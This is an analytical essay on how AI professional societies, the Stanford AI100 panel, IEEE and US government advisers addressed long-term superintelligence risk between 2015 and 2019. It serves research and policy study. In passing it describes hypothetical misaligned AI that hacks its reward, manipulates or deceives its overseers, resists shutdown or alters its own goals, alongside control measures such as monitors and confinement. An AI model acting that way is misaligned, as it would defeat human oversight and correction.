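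### Fear of AI does harm

1. Alarm about AI turns the public against it and leads to bad regulation.
2. Public hostility and bad regulation delay AI's benefits and hamper work on safety.
3. So people should approach AI with an open mind and not mainly with fear.

Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't establish whether the danger is real, because justified alarm could affect public opinion in the same way as mistaken alarm. If the danger is real, keeping quiet to protect the industry's reputation may do far more harm than a few years' delay. The panel therefore had to show on other grounds that the danger was remote before it could treat fear of it as the larger problem.

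Others put the point more sharply than the panel. Etzioni complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in an exchange with Musk that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, accused people who worried about AI of Luddism, or hostility to machines. Russell and Tegmark replied that expert scientists and engineers who make reasoned technical arguments about managing a powerful technology are showing "common sense".

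The charge that people worried about AI overlook its benefits was mostly false. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey opened the Future of Life Institute's research priorities with the unprecedented benefits that AI could bring, and gave those benefits as the reason to study how to avoid the pitfalls. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, November 2016), Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, wrote that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity.

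Russell also argued that the panel's supporters had reversed cause and effect. He said the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did more to hold back nuclear power than any warning had. Italy gave it up in 1990, other European countries announced plans to follow, and from 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. He concluded that if nobody deals with the risks of AI, there will be no benefits.

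This history also gives the panel some support, which Russell didn't acknowledge. Voters and governments, rather than the accidents themselves, closed most of the reactors, and someone who thinks they overreacted could cite the same countries to show that fear can stall a useful technology. Both sides could agree that a serious accident would damage public trust most, which is a reason to do the safety research early. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thought warnings unnecessary because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of any serious risk. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail.

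The most defensible part of this argument is its objection to lurid warnings, which may provoke clumsy laws. The panel also called a "vigorous and informed debate" about how to steer AI an urgent need, so it was not asking anyone to be silent. But such a debate would have had to include the best case for long-term risk, which the report left out.

### Present harms come first

1. AI already harms people, or soon will, through discrimination, surveillance, accidents and lost jobs.
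2. Attention and money are limited, and a speculative danger draws them away from these harms (unstated).
3. So attention belongs on the harms of the present.

The 2016 panel conveyed this by its choice of recommendations. AAAI's panel of 2008–09 had recommended it openly.

There are good arguments for the view. Present harms have identifiable victims. Researchers can also test a remedy on an existing system and learn within months whether it works, whereas someone studying the control of superintelligence in 2016 had nothing to test. Work on present systems may even be the best preparation for later ones, as the White House argued in October 2016 in a passage that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes.

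It is much less clear that near-term and long-term concerns competed. The Future of Life Institute's research priorities included both. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed the loss of jobs to machines alongside the question of whether machines would ever outdo humans at all intellectual tasks, and said that his institute was exploring both. This group was asking for a modest new programme, and nobody in it proposed taking researchers off discrimination or privacy. The panel offered no evidence that the new programme would take resources from that work.

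Lessons from present harms may not carry over to the long-term risk. An auditor who finds racial bias in a bank's lending software can tell the bank to withdraw it. That remedy works only if people can inspect the system and switch it off, which they can no longer do in the long-term scenario.

The panel did not apply the rule consistently, either, since it wanted an early debate on how to share AI's distant economic gains. It wrote that near-term design and policy decisions were likely to have "long-lasting influences" on how AI developed. If so, it was also worth thinking early about whether people could keep control of AI.

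### From "not imminent" to "no cause for concern"

The panel's finding about an imminent threat shows that there is no cause for concern at all only if imminent threats are the only ones that deserve concern. The panel never asserted this. In his e-mail to MIT Technology Review, Russell rejected the conclusion that there was no long-term risk, which he considered "implied by the report's dismissal of those who have raised long-term concerns". He seems right about the impression the report leaves, though a panellist could truthfully answer that the report does not state that conclusion.

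Later in 2016 Etzioni went further, arguing in the same magazine that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. According to Dafoe and Russell, he inferred this because most respondents to his poll had put superintelligence more than 25 years away, which he treated as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was worried all the same. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

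They added that Bostrom had never claimed that a breakthrough was close. He had written that it was "no part of the argument" of his book. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had argued almost two years before the Stanford report that the work should begin because it may take several decades, whether or not AI is near. So the panel was answering a claim that the more careful worriers had not made, rather than the argument they had already published.

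Russell later illustrated the point with an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it, because nobody can say in advance how long it would take. He used the example against Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a closer comparison was a project already under way to move the human race to Mars, with no thought for what people would breathe there.

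The asteroid comparison makes Russell's case look stronger than it was in one respect, because astronomers can calculate an impact date, while nobody in 2016 could calculate a date for superintelligence or be sure it would ever arrive. Etzioni made a similar objection, telling MIT Technology Review that the fearmongering was "not based on any data". In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, he insisted that scientists must assess claims about AI risk on data. Yet nobody can gather data on the behaviour of machines that do not exist, so the lack of data was an equally good reason to doubt confident reassurance.

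Russell's favourite example of confident reassurance is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be confident and wrong about what is possible in their own field. One anecdote proves little else, since people forget the many dismissals that turned out to be correct.

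### When should the work begin?

An example with invented figures makes the dispute about timing more precise. Suppose there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within 25 years, and that learning how to make such a system safe will take 20 years of research.

The 10% chance of AI arriving covers the whole 25 years, so 20 years of work begun in year 5 might finish too late. If the chance is spread evenly, it is 0.4 percentage points a year. The table assumes that this rate continues after year 25.

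| Work begins | Work ends | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 20 | 8% |
| Year 5 | Year 25 | 10% |
| Year 10 | Year 30 | 12% |
| Year 25 | Year 45 | 18% |

Even if work starts immediately, there is an 8% chance that human-level AI arrives before preparations are complete. Each year of delay adds 0.4 percentage points to that chance. If the whole 10% chance of human-level AI fell between years 20 and 25, the case for starting immediately would be stronger still, because doing so would remove all of the risk, while starting five years later would remove none.

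Whether a one-in-250 risk is worth paying to avoid depends on the costs. Suppose the research costs $200 million, and delaying it by a year saves 5% of that, or $10 million, because the money can earn a return in the meantime. If the research were certain to prevent the loss, starting immediately would pay for itself if the loss exceeded $10 million divided by 0.004, which is $2.5 billion. But the research might fail, or AI might have been harmless anyway. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the research makes the difference, the break-even loss is $25 billion. The loss is at least 20 years away, and discounting it at 5% a year raises the break-even figure to about $66 billion. If the chance of human-level AI within 25 years is 1% rather than 10%, the figure is about $660 billion. All of these sums are small compared with the loss of human control over civilisation, let alone extinction.

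On these assumptions, work should begin now, even though human-level AI has only a 10% chance of arriving within 25 years. Several other assumptions would favour waiting.

Waiting would be sensible if clear warning signs were sure to come early enough. Etzioni later proposed such signs and called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The forum post *new article from oren etzioni* lists them: software that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Etzioni thought success at the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. Watching for such signs is the best practical case for patience, but in the example a sign is useful only if it appears at least 20 years before human-level AI, and nobody had shown that any of these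 would.

Delay would also do no harm if each year of waiting shortened the work by a year. Research that would take 20 years if it began now might take only ten if it began ten years later, with better tools, more researchers and real systems to study, and so finish on the same date. This is plausible for work that many people can share, but less so for work in which each result depends on the one before.

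Early research might also concern the wrong kind of machine and so be wasted. Anyone who accepted the panel's view that existing methods were far from general intelligence had some reason to expect this. The reply is that some questions, such as how to specify what people want or how to keep a machine from resisting correction, arise for almost any design. Russell thought his three principles for such machines applied just as widely, but in 2016 he could not yet prove it.

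Companies might also solve the problem in the ordinary course of business. Russell partly conceded this in Scientific American, writing that the domestic robot industry would be finished if a badly designed robot cooked the family cat for dinner, so manufacturers have strong reasons to make machines that understand human values. The forum post similarly predicted that anyone who deployed self-driving cars and AI doctors would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem, but said that whether those solutions would still work for general AI was a separate debate. Such commercial pressure works best when early failures are small and visible.

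Finally, starting early might do harm as well as use research money. A public programme on the dangers of superintelligence could, for example, frighten legislators into blocking useful medical software. The panel's worry about fear is properly a reason to weigh such harm against the risk, though the panel gave no estimate of it.

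## What did the AI and engineering societies themselves say?

AI100's 2016 report represented only its authors' views, since AI100 has no members. Four membership societies, AAAI, ACM, IEEE and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), all issued or sponsored texts on the ethics or the future of AI from 2015 to 2019. None of these texts flatly denied that superintelligence could be dangerous, but most did not discuss the subject. An IEEE draft, the only one to discuss it at length, treated it far more seriously than AI100's panel did.

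### An article by two AAAI presidents

In autumn 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in ACM's magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Their *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had appeared that January, during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, as a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that helps computing researchers plan long-range work. The magazine labelled the autumn article as opinion, but a notice on the consortium's blog, Douglas's *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), introduced the pair by their AAAI offices. A reader could easily have taken the article for the society's view.

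Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, even if they judge the risks to be "very small and far in the future". This was probably the two writers' own view of the risks, because their next sentence begins "More importantly" and turns to near-term problems, but the "even if" could also be a concession to sceptical colleagues.

Unlike AAAI's 2009 panel and AI100's 2016 panel, Dietterich and Horvitz gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. They thought runaway self-improvement ran counter to what researchers understood about the limits of computational complexity, the study of how much more time and memory a problem requires as it grows. For many problems in learning and reasoning, the best known methods slow down exponentially, so adding one item to the problem may double the work. If a machine then designed a successor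 twice as fast as itself, the successor could handle only one more item in the same time.

That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence could grow without limit, but a weaker one to doubt that machines could greatly surpass people. Human brains face the same limits and get by with approximate answers, so a machine would only need better approximations. The two authors conceded that no formal work had explored the possibility deeply, and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

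They also described a danger that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. An autonomous system could be especially dangerous if it had access to devices that synthesise biologically active molecules, to a large share of the financial markets or to major weapons, and lacked careful human oversight. They said such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

Most of the article concerns five nearer-term problems: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine takes too literally, awkward handovers between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. It names the third after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In its example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour. The article notes that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are versions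 of this problem. It calls for systems that work out what people intend, stop to ask for guidance and always stay open to feedback.

This is misalignment on a small scale, so their near-term programme already contained some of the research that people worried about superintelligence were asking for. They didn't discuss whether the remedy would still work on a system that, like Russell's coffee robot, was capable enough to have a reason to avoid feedback.

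For the longer term, they called for "deeper study" of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to "even temporary losses of control". If the study found a significant risk, the field would have to develop safety practices. They named AI100 among the efforts that could do such work. But Horvitz and the rest of AI100's Standing Committee had just left loss of control out of the first panel's task, so the two authors were referring the question to a project that had set it aside for at least five years.

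### IEEE gives superintelligence a chapter

On 13 December 2016, an IEEE programme on AI ethics published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE had more than 400,000 members at the time and called itself the world's largest technical professional organisation. Over a hundred people contributed to the 136-page draft, in committees that each wrote one section. The fourth of its eight sections is called "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)".

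IEEE listed six members of the committee responsible for it. The chairs were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make superhuman AI safe, and Richard Mallah, who directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute. Carrick Flynn worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in computing theory at Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy ran a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville. Bart Selman had co-chaired AAAI's 2009 panel.

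Half of the committee therefore came from institutes that existed largely to study dangers of this kind. The chapter is poor evidence that engineers in general were worried, but it shows that IEEE was willing to let worried people write about the subject under its name. AI100's panel had deliberately given such views little weight, yet the two projects drew on some of the same people. Ryan Calo, who co-wrote the Stanford report, sat on IEEE's law committee. Alan Mackworth of AI100's Standing Committee sat on IEEE's committee on embedding values, and Horvitz and Russell both sat on its weapons committee. Little new evidence about AI can have emerged in the months between the two documents, so the choice of authors probably explains most of the difference.

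### What the chapter recommended

The committee began by saying that future AI might transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and might bring unprecedented prosperity. But it said a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed" unless the AI community worked to bring it about.

The first of the chapter's four issues is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Engineers give a system an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. If the formula is wrong or imprecise, the system may try to control the channel that delivers its reward. It may also fail in situations unlike those it was trained on, or do damage while it experiments. The committee also cited Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro for the argument about self-preservation and resources that AI100's panel had left out.

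IEEE's committee then set five goals for every AI research team:

- contribute to research on concrete safety problems;
- build tools that let operators understand how a system reasons, and learn enough about why it works to be sure that it will avoid these failures;
- develop secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe;
- make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or an unexpectedly rapid gain in their own ability;
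- keep systems "corrigible", meaning that they let their operators shut them down or modify them, and help if the task is difficult.

The last goal directly addresses loss of control. The full list responds to a question that Horvitz raised in his 2014 memo and that the Stanford report had left unanswered.

The second issue is that safety may be hard to add later. The committee's example was the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length at the start, which saved memory and looked elegant. A carelessly written program can therefore copy more text than it has room for and overwrite adjacent memory. Attackers still exploited this weakness decades later, and it might never have existed if the designers had considered security as well as memory. The committee concluded that teams hoping to build highly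 capable AI should choose, from the start, a development method that produces systems people can align.

The example supports early work better than the asteroid and Mars comparisons do, because it concerns a real design decision that engineers found very hard to reverse. But programmers coped by patching the flaws one at a time as attackers found them. The committee worried about systems for which that might be impossible, and no example from the history of software could show that such systems would exist.

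Under the same heading, the committee explained that a system is not "safe by design" if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only their restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. The committee still wanted restrictions, monitors and tripwires, but as a backup in case the design failed.

The third issue is that researchers may be too optimistic about the benefits and dangers of their own work. The committee recommended that review boards of impartial experts be involved from the start of a project. Teams would agree beforehand on events that trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. IEEE said that Google DeepMind and a company called Lucid AI already had boards. The committee also wanted designs that would lead to good outcomes whatever the "moral fortitude" of the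 team that built them.

The fourth issue is the effect on the world's economy and politics. The committee wanted researchers to share safety work across companies and borders, and to be able to raise concerns about their own laboratory "without fear of retribution". It was less sure that they should publish all their other research, because advances in capability might be dangerous. It also asked developers to adopt Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

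The chapter is a serious treatment compared with the few sentences in the Stanford report, but it has gaps. The committee did not estimate when such systems might arrive or how likely a disaster was. Its advice did not require a date because it depended on what a system could do. But the committee offered no measure of capability, so a team could not tell from the chapter when its own system had become dangerous enough for the advice to apply. The review boards would be voluntary, and the committee did not propose giving them the power to stop a project. A sceptic could also object that the committee cited several works by its own members.

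### Why the chapter disappeared

The programme's second draft, published in December 2017, kept the chapter. By then IEEE counted several hundred participants from six continents. The final version, which IEEE published in 2019 as the First Edition, has eleven chapters, none of them about AGI or superintelligence.

According to the acknowledgements in the First Edition, the programme was unable "for timing reasons" to include the chapters from the committees on superintelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality). The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

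This explanation is believable, since IEEE had no obvious reason to suppress a chapter on virtual reality, and Mallah remained on the programme's executive committee. But a late start cannot explain the missing superintelligence chapter. That committee published its chapter in the first draft, in 2016, before the committees on affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion), classical ethics and policy had produced anything, and all three of those subjects made it into the First Edition. Of the original eight subjects, only superintelligence and weapons lost their chapters altogether, and they were the two with the gravest possible harms. Perhaps controversial chapters take longer to review. The acknowledgements describe the chapter as unfinished or awaiting approval, with no mention of IEEE rejecting its argument.

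The omission mattered because the First Edition was the version that IEEE offered to governments and businesses as guidance. In its general advice, IEEE did ask governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, and to adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. But this advice assumes that people can still withhold a decision from a machine, and the missing chapter was about how to preserve that ability.

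The most detailed treatment of superintelligence from any of these societies was never IEEE policy. The drafts offered only "candidate recommendations" and invited comments, and the First Edition carries a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position.

### Codes and principles

The most authoritative texts contained the least about long-term risk. In January 2017, ACM's US policy council issued a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability. It set out seven principles: awareness of bias, access to redress, accountability, explanation, records of where data came from, auditability, and testing. These principles deal with software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, and they do not mention AGI.

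ACM followed with a new Code of Ethics in 2018. ACM SIGCAS, the society's group on computers and society, announced its adoption in a short notice, *2018 ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*. The code covers all of computing and doesn't mention superintelligence, but one provision could apply to it. Under this provision, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or else not deploy it. Read strictly, this is more demanding than anything in the IEEE chapter, because it specifies when engineers should not release a system. But the rule concerns deployment, and the IEEE committee was also worried about what might happen during development and testing.

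AAAI adopted its own code in 2019. According to its preamble, the code expresses "the conscience of the AI profession", but AAAI adapted the text from ACM's code. AIS, the Association for Information Systems, also adapted its code from ACM's, and its preamble begins with almost the same sentence as AAAI's. Neither ACM's code nor AAAI's discusses AGI. AAAI's omission adds little to what we learn from ACM's, because AAAI started from a text that ACM had written for every kind of computing professional.

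The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) drafted the society's brief guidelines in the first half of 2016, debated them with members at the annual meeting in June and then invited comments online. It revised the text in December, and the society's board approved it in 2017. JSAI published the Japanese version on 28 February and an English page on 3 May. Later that month it held a public discussion. According to JSAI's account of the event, the panel included a science fiction writer and Danit Gal, who represented IEEE among other institutions.

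The preamble to *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) defines the field's aim as enabling computers to have intelligence and to learn and act autonomously. It attributes the possible harm from AI to "abuse or misuse". This leaves out misalignment, which can cause harm without either. The later articles are broader. In the one on security, the society asks members to accept responsibility for keeping AI under control, but doesn't discuss what they should do if that becomes difficult.

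The ninth and last article, an unusual provision among these texts, requires AI itself to follow the guidelines if it is to become a member of society, or something like one. JSAI evidently imagined machines that could understand and obey a code of ethics, but it said much less about what would happen if such machines understood the code and disregarded it.

### A plan for twenty years of research

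In August 2019, AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium published a twenty-year roadmap for AI research in the United States. Its chairs were Yolanda Gil, then AAAI's president, and Selman, who was due to succeed her. The roadmap was mainly a case for public investment, including national research centres and shared resources that university researchers could not afford on their own.

The roadmap had three research themes. "Integrated intelligence" meant combining separate abilities into systems with a much broader range of abilities. "Meaningful interaction" covered collaboration between people and machines, including trust and responsibility. "Self-aware learning" included making machine learning robust and trustworthy. These themes partly overlap with the goals in the IEEE chapter, but the roadmap's priorities did not include keeping control of systems more capable than people.

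The 2016 Stanford panel had some excuse for saying little about long-term risk, because its task ended in 2030. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* had a much weaker excuse. It ran to about 2039 and sought public money to make AI more general, so broader intelligence can hardly have seemed too remote to plan for.

### Denial, postponement, silence and engagement

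The table sorts the texts into four kinds by their main emphasis. Denial means rejecting the danger as impossible or unfounded. Postponement means accepting that there may be a danger but putting other problems first, on the grounds that the danger is small or distant. Engagement means discussing how the danger could arise and what to do about it. Silence means not raising it.

| Text | Date | Who stood behind it | Kind |
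|---|---|---|---|
| *Rise of Concerns About AI* | 2015 | AAAI's president and a former president, writing for themselves | Postponement, with a call for study |
| IEEE drafts | 2016 and 2017 | A committee, for public comment | Engagement |
| ACM transparency principles | 2017 | ACM's US policy council | Silence |
| JSAI guidelines | 2017 | The society's board | Silence on superintelligence, though members must keep AI under control |
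| ACM code | 2018 | The society | Silence, with a general rule on unpredictable risks |
| AAAI code | 2019 | The society | Silence |
| IEEE First Edition | 2019 | An IEEE programme, with a disclaimer | No chapter, but a promise that one might follow |
| AAAI and consortium roadmap | 2019 | AAAI's leaders and workshop participants | Silence on control as a research priority |

No society's text denied long-term AI risk. The remark that came closest to denial, that superhuman robots are probably not even possible, was in AI100's report. People who cite that report as the view of "the AI profession" are therefore attributing to the societies a claim they did not make.

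The table also shows that the texts discussing superintelligence came from individuals or from a committee that was still collecting comments, while the texts that a society formally adopted left it out. This may be mostly because a board needs wording that thousands of members can accept, and it is easy to drop any subject on which they disagree.

### What silence can show

How much we can infer from a document's omission of superintelligence depends on how likely worried authors would have been to leave it out too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a document's authors are equally likely to be worried or unworried about superintelligence, and that unworried authors never mention it. Worried authors would leave it out of a short statement on algorithmic transparency perhaps nine times in ten, because it is off the topic, so its absence raises the probability that the authors were unworried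 only from 50% to about 53%. They might leave it out of a twenty-year research plan four times in ten, so its absence there raises the probability to about 71%.

By this standard, ACM's transparency principles are almost no evidence of what its members believed, and the codes of ethics are little better. The roadmap should be the most informative of the texts that are silent on long-term risk, but Selman, one of its two chairs, had served on the IEEE committee that wrote the chapter on superintelligence. At least one person responsible for the roadmap had therefore taken the subject seriously in print, and the roadmap still did not make it a priority. Committees leave topics out for many reasons, such as what their sponsors want to fund.

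The Japanese guidelines show even more clearly that a subject's absence from the final text does not mean the ethics committee never thought about it. The guidelines grew out of a scandal over sexism in the society, yet they did not mention sexism or gender discrimination.

An engineer who consulted the ACM and AAAI codes in 2019 would have found rules on privacy, honesty and discrimination, but nothing specific about building a system that might resist correction. Whatever the drafters privately believed, this left members without specific guidance on the problem. A society could easily have filled at least part of the gap by adapting the five goals that IEEE's committee had already drafted.

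### How common was the silence?

The societies were among many organisations, including companies, governments and charities, that published AI ethics guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 such documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. None of the eleven principles concerns AGI or human extinction specifically.

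At least one of the 84 documents in the review discussed long-term risk. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles of 2017 ask for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The review's totals don't show how many other documents discussed it, because warnings about harm of every kind were grouped under "non-maleficence", which appeared in 60 documents. A guideline with a whole chapter on superintelligence would count there once, the same as a guideline that only asked companies to test their products.

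Thilo Hagendorff compared a smaller set of 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about four-fifths of them. Hagendorff suggested that engineers can most easily find technical solutions for these requirements, or already have. If so, this is another possible explanation for the societies' silence, since in 2018 a company could buy or build a tool to check its software for bias, but nobody could offer a method for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

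## What did government advisers and national academies say?

In June 2016 the White House asked the public for views on AI, and AAAI and ACM's special interest group on AI both replied that fears of superintelligence were misplaced or premature. Official advisers in the United States later mostly agreed that such fears should not shape policy, although a federal research plan recommended work on long-term safety.

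### What the societies told the White House

The White House received 161 replies, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published extracts from some that October. Stephen Smith, replying for AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book presented it. He thought people had wrongly credited AI with general intelligence because of successes such as Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Sven Koenig, replying for the ACM group, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and "might never be realized".

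These replies come closer to denial than do the codes and principles the two societies adopted. But Smith also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He asked it to consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. He gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger.

Smith's main premise was that an AI system getting out of control is "no different from" the same failure in any other autonomous machine. If so, ordinary safety engineering should be enough. But people worried about superintelligence expected that a capable system with the wrong goal might try to stop humans from taking over, which a faulty autopilot does not do.

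Other replies ranged widely. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could acquire a will and consciousness of their own. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the concern was instead that machines might pursue their programmed goals "all too well". Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing was much more worried than the field's main scientific society, and expected "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" from AGI.

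### "Little impact on current policy"

On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", though it considered some attention to the possibility prudent.

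The council gave two reasons. First, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Second, it thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best preparation was to tackle the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring.

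The first reason was weaker than it looked. In the report's covering letter, two senior White House officials called it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. Yet the National Science and Technology Council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, only 24 years away. A researcher who agreed with both might put the chance at 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2040, a rise of 40 percentage points in four years. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. It also noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss, but that applies equally to the officials' 20-year forecast.

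Three of the report's 23 recommendations concern watching for progress. Officials had asked researchers how they might recognise that general AI was approaching, and received three kinds of answer:

- one system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housecleaning that a person can do;
- one method replaces several that researchers had used for different problems;
- researchers solve a specific technical challenge, most often transfer learning, in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could, for example, quickly learn to translate Chinese into French.

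President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He thought it somewhat prudent to choose benchmarks for general intelligence, and expected that later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Like Etzioni's canaries, this works only if the signs appear early enough to leave time for the research. The council itself warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. It recommended reporting milestones to senior officials but did not specify what the government should do when AI reaches one.

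The council's recommendation on "basic and long-term AI research" is easily mistaken for a response to long-term risk. It concerns research that takes many years to pay off, on the grounds that companies will underinvest in it. The explicit request for long-term safety work is in a companion document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The plan accepted that AI systems might eventually make substantial changes to their own software. It called for research on four defences:

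- monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended;
- ways to confine a system during evaluation;
- methods for inferring what users value;
- values that a system provably cannot alter when it modifies itself.

This takes up only a paragraph, but AI100's 2016 panel had recommended nothing like it.

### What the citations show

Grosz and Stone credited the Stanford report with helping to shape the White House workshops and the resulting documents. The workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July 2016 and the Stanford report appeared on 1 September, so any influence on the workshops must have come through drafts or conversations. The National Science and Technology Council cited the published report as a source for the history of AI and as one of several attempts to forecast the field, alongside AAAI's 2008–09 panel. It did not cite the report's finding that AI was no imminent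 threat to humankind. The two documents reached similar conclusions, but the citations don't show that the Council drew its conclusions from the Stanford report.

The evidence on AAAI's influence is similar. The society co-hosted one of the White House's five public workshops on AI. The council later recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies build a mature field of AI safety engineering, much as Smith had asked. But the council presented this as a common theme of a different workshop, on safety and control, so Smith's submission may not have influenced the recommendation.

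The research plan draws most clearly on the profession's own writing. In calling for more investment in AI safety, NITRD cited Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 article, the research priorities of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, and a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk. It also quoted the open letter of January 2015. Dietterich and Horvitz, the two AAAI presidents, had called the risks possibly very small and far off, but federal officials used their article to support safety research.

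### Would work on present problems be enough?

Only some long-term problems resemble present ones, which weakens the argument that the same policies are best whether or not long-term fears are justified. The argument is appealing because, if it is right, nobody has to settle whether those fears are justified.

There was good evidence of overlap. The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the workshop on safety and control. The paper describes five ways a cleaning robot might go wrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, in its reply to the White House, proposed four research topics for long-term safety. Two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, are also in the paper. Reward hacking is when a system earns its reward without doing what people wanted. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising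 a system when people can check only some of its work.

The table takes problems from these sources and from the research plan, and applies the argument for long-term risk to each.

| Problem | In a system of 2016 | In a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A cleaning robot covers a mess so that it no longer sees it | The system may deceive the people who inspect its work |
| Oversight | People have no time to check everything the robot throws away | People may be unable to judge the work even when they check it |
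| Unfamiliar conditions | Habits learned in a factory are dangerous in an office | The first serious mistake may be irreversible |
| Interruption | The robot does not understand that it has an off switch | The system has a reason to protect itself from the switch |
| Self-modification | Hardly arises | The system may alter the goals that engineers gave it |

Work on cleaning robots would therefore give researchers a start on reward hacking and oversight, though not a complete solution. Companies also had commercial reasons to do it, and Google and its laboratory X both told the White House that the problems in Amodei's paper were the right sort to work on. Companies had little reason to pay for research on interruption, however, if their robots didn't understand their switches. That research did not have to wait for a dangerous machine, since the Future of Humanity Institute had already worked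 on interruption with Google DeepMind.

In replies that MIRI collected, several people identified this gap. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote that the profitable cycle of AI investment could leave too little funding for safety research outside the focus of companies and many academic groups. Ian Goodfellow of the AI company OpenAI thought public funding could help researchers work early on building systems that learn what their users want, instead of reacting to serious problems later.

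People also disagreed about method. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the safety workshop that the best protection available at the time was extensive testing, in which engineers list the bad outcomes they can think of and create tests to rule out each one. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that trial and error would be the wrong approach to superintelligent machines. A powerful system might get around constraints in ways its makers had not imagined, so he wanted a theory that could predict its behaviour before anyone ran it, even in a test. Both could be right, since Moore was speaking of existing systems. But if Critch was right, years of practice at testing ordinary software would not produce the theory he thought was needed.

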